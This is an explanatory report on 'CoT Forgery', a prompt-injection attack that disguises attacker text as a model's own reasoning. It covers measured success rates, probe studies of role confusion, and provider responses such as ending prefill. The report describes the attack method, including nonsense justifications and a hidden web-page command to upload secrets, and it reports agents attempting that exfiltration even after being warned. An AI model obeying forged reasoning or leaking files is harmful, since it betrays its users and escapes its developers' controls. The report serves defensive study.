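# Defences against CoT Forgery and how AI developers responded

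## Roles, reasoning and the forged-reasoning attack

CoT Forgery is an attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models write out private reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. In CoT Forgery, an attacker writes text that sounds like this reasoning and places it in a chat message or on a web page. The model then treats the text's conclusions as its own and acts on them.

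*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the attack and proposes why it works. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui are independent researchers, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell teaches at MIT. Their explanation matters for defences because it attributes the attack to a fault in something very basic, the way a model works out where the words in its input came from.

### One stream of text

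A person using a chatbot sees a conversation with turns, but the model receives a single string of text containing the developer's standing instructions, everything the user has typed, any results from web searches or file lookups, and the model's own earlier answers and reasoning. Software splits the string into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts the next token, the software adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats. Each prediction is based only on this string and the weights the model learned in training.

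Ye and colleagues point out some odd results of this. If someone deletes a turn from the string, the model has no record of the exchange, and if someone rewrites one of its old answers, the model processes the new wording as what it said. People can easily tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because only the speech comes in through their ears. A model receives its own reasoning, the user's request and the contents of a random web page through the same channel.

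Developers deal with this by giving each stretch of text a role, which is a label for its source. Special markers called role tags show where each role begins and ends. Role names vary between models, but five roles cover most of a chat.

| Role | Where the text comes from | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer of the product | Standing orders, which outrank the user's |
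| User | The person typing | Instructions, unless they conflict with the system's |
| Tool | Web pages, files and other outside data | Information to use, never orders to follow |
| Reasoning | The model, before it answers | Its own conclusions, ready to act on |
| Assistant | The model, in its visible answer | What it has already told the user |

System messages have the most authority, followed by user messages and then tool messages. *Chain-of-Thought Spoofing Targets Reasoning AI Models* (Papp, 2026) gives the example of a system instruction not to discuss illegal things, which overrides a user's request for a cocaine recipe. Reasoning doesn't fit neatly into this ranking, because it isn't an instruction from anyone, yet models act on it mostly without question. They largely have to, since a model that re-derived every conclusion it had reached a paragraph earlier would get no benefit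 from reasoning.

Developers added role tags in stages to solve immediate engineering problems, and nobody designed them as a security system. In 2020, a user who typed an arithmetic problem into GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might get another problem back instead of an answer, because the model continued whatever text it received. People found they could get answers by laying the question out like a script, with one label for the person and another for the assistant. With ChatGPT, in 2022, the labels became tags that software inserts and users cannot edit. Tool tags came later, when models began to call outside functions, and reasoning tags came when models got a private scratchpad. Models now also rely mostly on these tags to determine whom to obey.

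The tags are fairly hard to fake through a normal chat window or a web page. The provider's software adds them after the user presses send, and it can break any imitation the user types into ordinary characters, so that the model doesn't receive it as a real tag. (Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can write whatever tags they like.) CoT Forgery imitates the style of the text that usually sits between the tags and, as Papp notes, does not try to forge the tags themselves, so a filter that strips out fake tags will not catch it.

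### Prompt injection

CoT Forgery is a form of prompt injection, a family of attacks in which a model obeys text from a low-trust source as if it came from a high-trust one. The textbook case involves an agent, a model that can take actions such as browsing, running commands or sending files. A user asks the agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to upload a private file. The tags mark the whole page as tool text, so the agent should treat the instruction only as data, but agents often carry it out anyway.

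Researchers score these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. The rate depends on both the model and the set of attacks used to test it. Ye and colleagues cite a test of late-2025 models in which skilled people, free to revise an attack until it worked, succeeded nearly 100% of the time, even though the same models scored almost perfectly on the standard prompt-injection benchmarks of the time. A low rate against a fixed list of attacks may only mean that the model's training covered those attacks.

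Ordinary injections imitate the user because users have the authority to give commands. Ye and Cui saw that a model follows its own reasoning even more readily, and that it would do the same with text that passed for its reasoning. They and Hadfield-Menell call the underlying fault role confusion, meaning that the model treats text as belonging to the role it sounds like, whatever its tag.

Most jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, rely on persuasion. The attacker supplies a story about why the request is legitimate, the model weighs the story, and the worse the request is, the harder the model resists. A forged passage instead imitates the model's own deliberation and states the decision that the rules permit the request. If the model takes the passage for its own work, it has no outside claim left to assess. Ye and colleagues report that the attack worked regardless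 of how extreme the request was, which is what one would expect if no persuasion were involved. Teaching a model to see through bad arguments may therefore not help much, because the model never treats the passage as an argument.

### How often it worked

In their main test, the researchers used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection of questions that a safe model should refuse. They tested six OpenAI models: the two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, the older commercial model o4-mini, and three models of the GPT-5 family. Each model received every request both on its own and with forged reasoning attached. Another language model judged the replies and recorded a success only if the target had given the harmful information. Refusals and replies that drifted into harmless content counted as failures.

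Requests without forged reasoning succeeded 0 to 4% of the time. Adding it raised the success rate to over 80% on both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17 and 52% on the GPT-5 family.

Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers trick chatbots into sharing how to make cocaine* (2026) and the conference abstract of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* both give the attack's success rate as roughly 60%. That figure is an average, and rates varied widely among OpenAI's models. The GPT-5 models had additional safety machinery, including rule-based checks on reasoning, which may account for their lower rates, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. Secrecy about the reasoning seems a poor explanation for the gap. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) advertises full access to the chain of thought, which lets a forger study its style, but OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw reasoning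 and the attack still succeeded against that model more than 80% of the time.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason explicitly about safety policy before it answers. The resulting reasoning had a terse, recognisable style, full of talk about what policy allows, that was very easy to copy. This style may have made the attack easier to discover, but it cannot be the whole reason the attack works. When the researchers ran the attack unmodified on three models from Chinese developers, it succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on Minimax-M2.

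The agent version of the attack placed the forgery in a web page instead of the chat. The researchers hid an instruction in each of 100 Wikipedia pages to find a file of secrets and send it to an outside server, along with forged reasoning that justified doing so. The agent was only asked to summarise the page. Agents attempted the theft in 56 to 70% of cases, depending on the model, counting attempts whether or not the upload succeeded. In one run that the researchers reproduce, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent went ahead even after noting that uploading secrets was off limits.

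Warnings achieved little in chat either. In a follow-up using another set of harmful requests, ClearHarm, the researchers added a system instruction to watch for manipulative messages, particularly fake reasoning. The attack's success rate fell from 97 to 92% on gpt-oss-120b and from 88 to 83% on o4-mini, and stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to recognise the forgery. This suggests that telling a model to be careful is a weak defence.

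### Style against argument

Two ablations, experiments that change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, test the claim that persuasion has little to do with it.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the reasoning style but made the argument nonsensical. In the forged passages, the request was now allowed because the user had a lucky coin, wore a green shirt or owned a dog, or because it was after ten at night. On average, these justifications worked about as well as ones tailored to the request, and slightly better on some models.

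In the other, they kept the argument and removed the style, rewriting each passage in ordinary prose. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. A human reader would say that the two versions mean the same thing. Sentence structure did most of the work: normalising the syntax alone brought success down from 61% to 26%. Replacing one common two-word phrase brought it down to 42%. (Tom's Hardware reports that last drop as 19%; it is 19 percentage points, or nearly a third of the successes.)

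The attack still worked with the lucky-coin argument, but the rewrite weakened it. If the models had been weighing the argument, the reverse should have happened. This is the paper's best evidence that forged reasoning succeeds through imitation, and it doesn't depend on a theory of what goes on inside the model.

This leaves open the possibility that a model recognises that a passage came from the user but defers to it anyway because of its style. The researchers argue instead that the model mistakes the source, because role probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activations, scored the forged passages as reasoning. A model that misreads the source of its input needs better boundaries between roles, while one that reads the source correctly and still defers needs different training about whom to obey.

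All the percentages above come from models that were current in late 2025. Ye and colleagues say that by June 2026 the leading closed models could mostly resist the attack.

### Who had the attack, and when

Most people who have heard of CoT Forgery heard of it in July 2026. Tom's Hardware covered it on 1 July, and Papp covered it for the hobbyist site Hackaday on 2 July. The paper was on the programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which was to open in Seoul on 6 July. OpenAI had received the attack the previous summer as an entry in a contest it ran.

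On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models and, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, launched a red-teaming challenge for them. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. The challenge ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) gives the rules. Entrants had until 26 August to submit up to five previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, each with prompts, outputs and a way to reproduce the result. Judging was to finish on 11 September, and ten winners would get $50,000 each.

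Durner, a fellow participant, describes Ye and Cui's entry, *Policy over Values: Alignment Hacking via CoT Forgery*, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The entry added invented deliberations about invented policy to the user's prompt, including the one about the lucky coin. It came with code and a classifier, trained on the model's activations, that grouped the injected text with the model's own reasoning. It also showed that the attack worked on o4-mini. The entry therefore already contained the core of the 2026 paper, namely the attack, the explanation and a first measurement supporting it. The version Durner describes worked through the chat prompt, while the hidden web-page version and the wider range of models appear in the later paper.

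The attack was invented no later than August 2025, when the contest closed, although Ye and colleagues date it to "late 2025". They and Tom's Hardware say that it won the contest. More precisely, it won one of ten equal prizes, and Durner says there were more than 600 submissions. The judges had decided by 23 September, because another winner, the AI governance company Holistic AI, was publicising its prize by then.

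Sculley and colleagues list three judges from OpenAI, including co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and one from Anthropic, the safety researcher Samuel Marks. Durner writes that Marks and OpenAI's D. Sculley gave talks at the closing workshop, which the rules scheduled for 7 October, before the prize-winning teams presented their work. At least one Anthropic researcher was therefore well placed to learn of the attack in autumn 2025, as was anyone who read Durner's blog, which summarised the entry and linked to it in the week of the workshop. The preprint appeared in March 2026, and a plain-language write-up, last updated in June, brought the argument to a wider audience.

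The first July headlines came a little over ten months after the contest deadline. If OpenAI made a change in November 2025, for example, it could have been reacting to the contest but not to the press. It could also have been reacting to neither, since companies had been fighting prompt injection for years and had many other reasons to tighten their systems. Dates can rule out an influence, but establishing one requires more evidence, ideally the developer's own statement that it made the change because of CoT Forgery.

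## What the researchers recommended

Ye and colleagues argue that teaching models to spot known attacks will not end prompt injection. They say models need to recognise which role a text came from, however an attacker has worded it, an ability they call role perception. The paper gives developers this diagnosis and some research questions, but it does not list specific fixes or ask any company to change its API. Much of the evidence comes from measurements inside open models, so the advice depends on how reliable those measurements are.

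### How to build a role probe

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for every token the model processes. This list, called an activation, encodes what the model has computed about the token so far. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts some fact about the token from an activation. If a very simple probe can do this reliably, the activation must hold the information in an accessible form.

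A role probe predicts which role tag a token sits inside. Real conversations are poor training data for it because their tags and writing style always match. Text in user tags looks like questions, and text in reasoning tags sounds like someone thinking aloud. A probe could score perfectly by learning the style, the tag or any mixture of them, and nobody could tell which.

So the researchers held the text fixed and changed only the tag:

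1. They collected ordinary web text that belongs to no role in particular, 1,250 passages for each model. (An example in their write-up is the heading of a barbecue class for beginners.)
2. They wrapped the same passage in each of the five role tags.
3. They ran every copy through the model and recorded the activation of each token, leaving out the tags themselves. The main results use a middle layer.
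4. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the activation alone, which tag surrounded the token.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each role and converts the sums into probabilities. The probability for the reasoning role is CoTness. For a token *t* with activation *h*,

CoTness(*t*) = P(CoT | *h*)

A CoTness of 85% means the probe estimates an 85% chance that the token is inside reasoning tags. Userness, Toolness and the other scores work the same way. All of them are estimates from a classifier outside the model, which does not output these scores.

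### What the probes measured

The researchers first tried the probes on a short chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the visible answers. When they deleted every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, as if the user had typed all of it, the reasoning-style text still scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness.

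This is surprising because the probe was trained only to detect the effect of tags. Reasoning-style writing apparently produces the same internal signal as a reasoning tag, and the style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

It is also one conversation on one model. The larger experiment covered 200 conversations and four open models, but it tested user-style and assistant-style text inside tool tags. User-style text there scored 76 to 88% on Userness and below 20% on Toolness. In a note to their write-up, Ye and colleagues say that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well, but fewer separated reasoning as cleanly, and that gpt-oss-20b is especially good at separating reasoning. The evidence that style outweighs tags is therefore fairly broad for user text but much narrower for reasoning, the role CoT Forgery imitates.

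Forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, probably because forgers use more of the telltale phrasing than the model normally does. Rewriting the forgeries in ordinary prose lowered their score to 29%. Smaller edits produced scores in between, and attack success fell along with CoTness. Changing only the pronouns had little effect (CoTness fell from 79% to 75%, and attack success from 61% to 58%), whereas normalising the sentence structure weakened the attack most and cut CoTness to 42%.

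The researchers then tested whether the score predicts which attacks will work. They ranked 626 attempts by the CoTness of the injected text and split them into groups. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. A second experiment used ordinary agent injections, which imitate the user, so the researchers measured Userness instead. They kept the command the same and varied only the wording around it, using 212 templates, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest Userness group to 70% in the highest.

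The 9-to-90 figure needs some care because the 626 attempts mix the forgeries with their rewritten versions, and the previous experiments had already established that the forgeries work and the rewrites mostly don't. Any score that distinguished the two groups would produce a steep rise, even if it had nothing to do with roles. The agent experiment is better evidence because the command stayed the same throughout, and Userness still predicted success among templates that declared the same role.

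### The argument for role perception

The recommendation rests on three premises:

- A model that resists an injection does so either by role perception or by attack memorisation.
- Current models resist by attack memorisation.
- Attack memorisation fails when the attacker finds new wording.

A lasting defence therefore needs role perception. Ye and colleagues take the distinction between role perception and memorisation from earlier work by Zihao Wang and others. If a web page hides a command to upload secrets, an agent with role perception recognises the page as tool text and ignores the command, while one that relies on memorisation refuses because the request looks like attacks from its training. Both agents resist this attack, but only the first would also resist a command unlike any it has seen.

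The claim that memorisation fails has the best support. Skilled attackers beat models with near-perfect benchmark scores, and a controlled training experiment now supports the claim too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that impersonate the user, either by copying how users write or by copying the formatting that surrounds a user's message. They trained one copy of the open model Qwen3.5-27B against each kind of attack. Each copy then did very well on new attacks of the kind it had trained on. Training against copied formatting gave no protection against copied writing, and training against copied writing helped only slightly against copied formatting.

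This supports the premise, but "memorisation" understates what the trained models learned, because they coped with attacks they had never seen, provided these were of a familiar kind. They failed against a different kind of imitation. A developer could reasonably hope that training on many forgeries would stop most others, while still expecting the next new kind of attack to succeed.

It is harder to establish that current models rely on memorisation, because this is a claim about why an attack failed, and a refusal looks the same whatever the reason. Ye and colleagues infer it from the gap between benchmarks and human attackers, and from the probes. Edelman and colleagues asked newer models directly whether a given snippet came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by misleading content but was fooled by fake formatting, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content than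 by formatting alone. So style isn't the only cue, and models differ in which cues they use. Most important for defence, the models seldom seemed to use the genuine tag, which is the only reliable cue.

The weakest premise in Ye and colleagues' argument is that resistance must come from either role perception or memorisation. Their own June note on the leading closed models describes something that fits neither very well. Those models now mostly withstand CoT Forgery, apparently by detecting that the forged passage differs in style from their own reasoning. This relies on style rather than role perception, and it doesn't require the model to have seen the particular forgery before. The researchers treat it as a kind of memorisation and object that it also makes models distrust their real reasoning.

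A model might also refuse because the action is bad whoever asks for it. The researchers reasonably answer that an agent treating every upload as suspicious will also refuse uploads its user wants, so the model's judgement replaces the user's authority. But their argument leaves out protections outside the model. If the surrounding software blocks an agent from sending files to unknown servers, the secrets won't leak that way even when the agent has completely misread the web page. Such a block doesn't help when a chatbot gives out a drug recipe, because the harmful output is the text itself. The argument therefore shows only that models need role perception if they are to provide the security themselves.

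Role perception would not be enough either, as two comments on Ye's write-up suggest. Ye also posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, under the title *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection* (2026). One commenter distinguishes identifying a source from granting it authority. A model could label a passage correctly and still obey it, so training has to reward the refusal as well as the label. Another notes that the tool role covers both the output of a calculation, which a model should usually believe, and a stranger's web page, which it often shouldn't, so knowing that a text came from a tool doesn't settle how far to trust it.

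### Does role confusion cause the attack?

The main published criticism is that a probe score could predict attacks without playing any part in causing them. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer, compares the score to a thermometer, which can identify people who are ill, although cooling it would not cure them. Mogford rebuilt the experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card, and the main results pointed in the same direction. Mogford then tried to find out whether what the probe measures drives the model's behaviour.

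The natural way to test whether CoTness matters is steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the text. Mogford steered CoTness up and down on 16 harmful questions and saw little change in attack success, which seemed to show that CoTness doesn't matter. Mogford then checked the method by steering along a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones. That barely worked either, and pushing refused attacks towards compliance lowered their success from 25% to 19% instead of raising it. Because steering couldn't change behaviour as intended even with a purpose-built direction, the experiment couldn't show whether CoTness matters, and Mogford withdrew the claim that it doesn't.

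A stronger method, activation patching, copies a whole stretch of activations from one run into another. Replacing the activations of a forged passage with those of its plain rewrite cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much.

Mogford still doubted the role explanation for two reasons. About 95% of the internal difference between forgeries and rewrites lay outside the directions that the role probe uses, and the probe no longer predicted success when Mogford compared forgeries only with other forgeries. Neither result is decisive, because both come from one model and 16 questions.

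Charles Ye, commenting as charlescye, largely agreed about the probes. Ye wrote that they measure something downstream of the model's sense of role, and that the researchers' own promising steering results had turned out not to be robust. But Ye defended the causal claim using instrumental variables, a method from economics. If you can't control a suspected cause directly, you find something else that shifts it and see whether the outcome shifts too. In the agent experiment, that something is the wrapping around a fixed command. Any hidden factor behind the result would have to respond to both real role tags and plain-text claims about roles, and also drive obedience. Ye thinks any such factor is the model's sense of role or a component of it.

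The argument is good, but it assumes that the wrapping affects obedience only through role. A label might also make a command stand out from the rest of the page. Ye concedes that the CoT Forgery experiment is messier, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once. He thinks this may be why prediction fails among forgeries alone.

*Steering role confusion* (2026) supplied the missing intervention for user text. The researchers did the work in July on a training programme run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which had also supported the original paper. They measured how the model's activations for the same command differed between a user label and a tool label, and used that difference instead of the probe's direction. Adding it to gpt-oss-20b's activations raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%, and subtracting it from commands labelled as the user's cut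 success to almost zero. They ran 50 attempts at each steering strength. They did not try this with CoTness because they had no clean way to isolate it, and they call that question open.

The layer at which researchers intervene also seems to matter. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether small open models distinguish a command they should carry out from the same command quoted as material to work on. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe could detect the distinction at layers where editing it never changed the model's choice of tool. The same kind of edit a few layers later changed between 82 and 98% of choices. So a probe that works well at one layer isn't evidence that what it detects has a causal role, but a failed attempt to steer the model at that layer doesn't rule out a causal role elsewhere.

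Other researchers have tested the probes on newer open models, with middling results. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared how well five internal signals separated attacks from harmless prompts on a Qwen and a Gemma model, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their adapted role probe, which measured resemblance to system text, scored 0.82 and 0.80 on attacks that succeeded and 0.63 and 0.76 on attacks that failed. This fits the theory, since successful attacks should cause more confusion. But a measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's task did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. Role confusion seems to be a real part of prompt injection, but there is little reason to think it explains all of it.

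### From open models to frontier models

Running a role probe requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they list larger models as future work. Their statements about language models in general extend beyond the models they probed.

Behaviour provides some evidence about the commercial models of late 2025. Removing the reasoning style weakened CoT Forgery on every OpenAI model the researchers attacked, including the closed ones, as expected if those models shared the fault. This doesn't show whether their activations look like those of gpt-oss-20b.

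The inference to later models is weaker still. One LessWrong reader objected that larger models can sometimes tell when someone else has written part of their side of a conversation, and that the researchers had tested a warning only on models too weak to show this. One of the researchers answered that models tend to notice such tampering when the inserted text is odd or inconsistent, so they are still relying on the text itself. That may be right, but nobody outside the AI companies can check it with a probe.

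Behavioural tests on newer models support part of the claim. Edelman and colleagues combined imitation of a user's wording with imitation of chat formatting. In their own set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The setting favoured the attacker, who could insert any characters into a tool's output, including ones that a careful product would filter. Because the attack impersonated the user, the results provide little evidence about forged reasoning, but they make it hard to argue that frontier models had acquired general role perception by the autumn of 2026.

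The probes give good evidence that a few open models have a fault, which could plausibly explain similar behaviour in other models. They can't show that a frontier model that now resists forged reasoning still has the same fault internally.

### What the researchers asked for

The paper closes with open questions, four of which concern prompt injection:

- **Testing defences.** Role probes could show whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or merely adds more attack patterns to its repertoire.
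- **Other attacks.** Researchers could check whether further families of prompt injection also work through role confusion.
- **Cleaner boundaries.** How can model design and training make the internal representations of different roles properly separate?
- **Detection.** Could a mismatch between a text's real role and the role a probe assigns to it flag an attack before the model answers?

The remaining suggestions are for research on roles more generally and aren't defences against CoT Forgery. Ye and colleagues ask whether models should have extra roles, such as one for plans, so that an agent treats its plan as a commitment. They also suggest studying whether an enthusiastic product page can shift a shopping agent's mood enough to change what it recommends.

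In the LessWrong discussion, Ye went a little further and called training the "first class solution", but expected it to be difficult. Models probably learn the link between style and speaker during pretraining, from huge amounts of ordinary text, and it may be hard to override with later training.

The paper's recommendations don't cover whether API customers should be able to write part of a model's turn, or how a provider should send reasoning to a customer's software and accept it back. A developer that later restricted either practice may have had CoT Forgery in mind, but it wasn't following a recommendation from this paper.

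Some accounts overstate what the researchers recommended. The researchers mentioned both design and training in a question they left open, and Ye leaned towards training, but Clauday's *The scariest prompt injection yet* reports that they argued the fix has to be architectural. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog listed "greater role salience", meaning stronger signals of where each piece of text came from, among the possible solutions. The paper describes such methods in its survey of other people's defences but doesn't endorse any of them.

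### How other experts responded

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", linked to the write-up on 22 June 2026. He praised the researchers for publishing a readable version and called the resulting jailbreaks "very concerning". He also wrote that they had confirmed that models cannot distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. That claim is stronger than their finding, which was that the models they tested distinguished the two poorly. The researchers also asked how to train better boundaries, which suggests they did not think it impossible.

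Schneier, a well-known security expert, followed three days later. In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), he called the work fascinating, summed it up in a sentence and quoted its conclusion. LessWrong's moderators picked out the post for readers, and the blogger Giles Thomas, in *Thoughts on Role Confusion* (2026), thought the idea seemed to explain a lot of jailbreaks. These experienced readers found the explanation plausible, but the scrutiny of the probe evidence came from Mogford and the people who followed up that work.

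The sharpest disagreement with the recommendation itself appeared in the comments under Schneier's post. Clive Robinson accepted that models lack role perception but denied that acquiring it would end the cycle of blocking one attack only for another to appear. Robinson argued that people have never been able to identify sources infallibly, which is why impersonation fraud is so widespread, and that a model will do no better. A LessWrong commenter also compared models with people, noting that instructions from a boss and from a stranger reach us through the same eyes and ears, and that many people recognise their bank's website by its logo even though the address is much harder to fake.

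Robinson concluded that developers should treat prompt injection like social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaking security rules, and limit the damage with existing security mechanisms. This is compatible with most of Ye and colleagues' findings. Better role perception would make attacks rarer, but a company that can't yet train it into a model still controls what its software allows into the conversation.

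## Limits on prefilled and user-supplied reasoning

A provider's software assembles all the text a hosted model receives, so the provider can decide which parts a customer may write. A customer can insert text into the parts reserved for the model in four ways: typing a role tag, writing the start of the model's answer, filling in the field that carries its reasoning, or running an open model with a custom template. Providers can restrict the first three but not the last. They had most of these restrictions in place before CoT Forgery became public, but none of them stops the attack.

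### Typed tags

Models mark roles with a few reserved tokens, which hosted services never produce from what a user types. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, give the example of Claude, which might receive a typed tag as a bracket, a word and another bracket, each a separate token. Users could not write ChatGPT's role tags in 2022 either, so this protection is much older than CoT Forgery.

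Cleaning makes a fake tag different from a real one, but the model still has to distinguish them, and Gemini 3.6 Flash often failed to do so in Edelman and colleagues' tests. Attacks using plain-text labels that attribute a command to the user can also work, and these labels contain no tag to clean. A filter could delete them, but it would also damage a lot of legitimate text, including any interview transcript.

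### Prefilled answers

Customers' software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). Each request contains a list of messages with their roles, normally ending with the user's latest message. The provider's software then opens an assistant turn, and the model starts writing. With prefill, the customer ends the list with a partly written assistant message, and the model continues from its last word. The text the model receives does not show that someone else wrote the beginning of that message.

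Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* illustrates this with a question about Claude's favourite colour. The customer begins Claude's answer by conceding that an AI has no favourite, picks green anyway and stops at "because", so the model only has to supply a reason. Most uses were more routine. An opening brace made Claude output JSON, a common data format, immediately, and a character's name in brackets helped it stay in a role. Some developers used prefill to get past refusals they considered unnecessary, but the same technique could also bypass refusals that were justified.

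Anthropic withdrew prefill with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026 according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The API now returns an error for requests that use prefill. Anthropic gave two reasons. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports its safety testing, calls prefill "a significant avenue for misuse" in earlier models. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. Both explanations are plausible, and neither mentions CoT Forgery.

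The change came five months after the contest closed and about a month before the preprint, but this timing doesn't establish whether the attack played a part. Prefill was in any case a poor way to forge reasoning on Claude, because Anthropic offered it only when extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers, was off. A customer could begin the visible answer with prose that resembled reasoning but could not use prefill to write in the reasoning role.

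The developer guide offers a replacement for each common use.

| Old use of prefill | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, a feature that makes answers fit a given template |
| Skipping introductory phrases | An instruction in the system message, with software to strip any that slip through |
| Avoiding needless refusals | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |
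| Resuming an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks for the rest |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in user messages, or supplied through tools |

Structured outputs left beta testing on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 came out, so developers who needed fixed formats had an alternative to prefilling. To continue an interrupted answer, the customer still tells the model what it supposedly wrote, but does so in a user message. This replacement is more relevant to security because the model can treat the text as an unverified claim.

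The restriction is in the API, so the model can still continue a prefilled answer. Anthropic kept prefill for its internal auditor, an AI system that probes new models for bad behaviour, because it helps draw out a model's descriptions of itself. Anthropic told the auditor's scoring model that bad behaviour after a prefill did not represent an opportunity for real-world misuse. That is reasonable as long as the API stays closed to prefill.

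Older models still allowed prefilling. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that, as of July 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and every Gemini model they tested, from Gemini 3.1 Pro down to the small 3.1 Flash Lite, accepted a prefilled answer. They name no GPT model that did. In an August blog post with the same title as the paper, Simon Willison (2026) confirmed that prefilling still worked in Haiku 4.5.

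Anthropic's smallest model line, Haiku, accepted prefill for eight months after Opus 4.6 stopped accepting it. Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, does not accept prefill, and Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. An old model with prefill is less dangerous than a new one because it is less capable, but it can still be useful to an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues chose Haiku 4.5 to read out the hidden reasoning of stronger Claude models partly because it accepted prefill.

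A customer who wants Claude to misbehave can also invent whole turns, sending a made-up history in which Claude has already cooperated several times and then asking for more. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 less vulnerable to this than other models, but still vulnerable. According to the developer guide, customers may still add assistant messages earlier in a conversation.

Banning invented earlier answers would be awkward, because the API normally keeps no record of a conversation between requests. The customer's software stores the history and resends all of it with each request, so genuine earlier answers arrive the same way as invented ones. In November 2026 Anthropic began testing an option that keeps the conversation on its own servers. The option is meant to make requests smaller and faster, and customers can still send the history themselves.

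### Reasoning fields

Claude's reasoning reaches the customer in a block with two parts: a readable text field, which holds a summary or nothing, and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software stores the encrypted copy and returns it with the next request. In *Thinking*, its guide to this feature, Anthropic tells developers to send the blocks back unchanged. If the readable field was empty, the server ignores any text the customer has added there and rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy, so forged reasoning typed into that field has no effect on the model.

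On 16 March 2026, Anthropic introduced an option to leave the readable field empty so that answers start streaming sooner. The CoT Forgery preprint appeared the same month, but Anthropic announced the option as a speed improvement, so it is weak evidence of a reaction to the preprint.

OpenAI and Google also send reasoning out in encrypted form. Panfilov and colleagues explain that the encryption includes an authentication code, which lets a provider detect and reject an altered block. This prevents customers from supplying reasoning they wrote themselves. In July 2026, however, they could still send a genuine block back in the wrong place, a separate weakness that led to fixes in August.

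### Discarding old reasoning

A provider can also delete a model's reasoning after a turn ends, which removes anything an outsider planted there. Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 worked this way by default. In its guide *Extended thinking*, AWS tells customers who use Claude through Amazon that they don't need to remove old reasoning themselves because the API ignores it. On 28 October 2025, Anthropic gave developers a setting to manage the clearing, as part of a set of tools for keeping long conversations to a workable size.

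By July 2026, newer models had moved the other way, with Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series all keeping reasoning from earlier turns. This is useful for long tasks. Suppose an agent rules out four possible causes of a software bug in its first turn, but mentions only the fifth in its answer. If the fix fails and the user comes back, an agent without its old reasoning may investigate the same four causes again.

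Dropping reasoning blocks can cost developers money because the model may have to repeat work. Anthropic warns in its help-centre article *Preserved thinking* that dropping them "can significantly increase output tokens" and recommends it only as a stopgap. Keeping the blocks also lets the API reuse more of its earlier processing of the conversation, which makes requests cheaper and faster, though developers still pay for the reasoning that stays in the conversation.

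Discarding reasoning at the end of a turn improves security less than it appears to, because a turn can be very long. An agent that calls fifty tools to answer one request is still in a single turn, and Anthropic requires the customer's software to return the agent's reasoning intact throughout. Discarding therefore gives no protection while the agent is reading strangers' web pages and acting on them.

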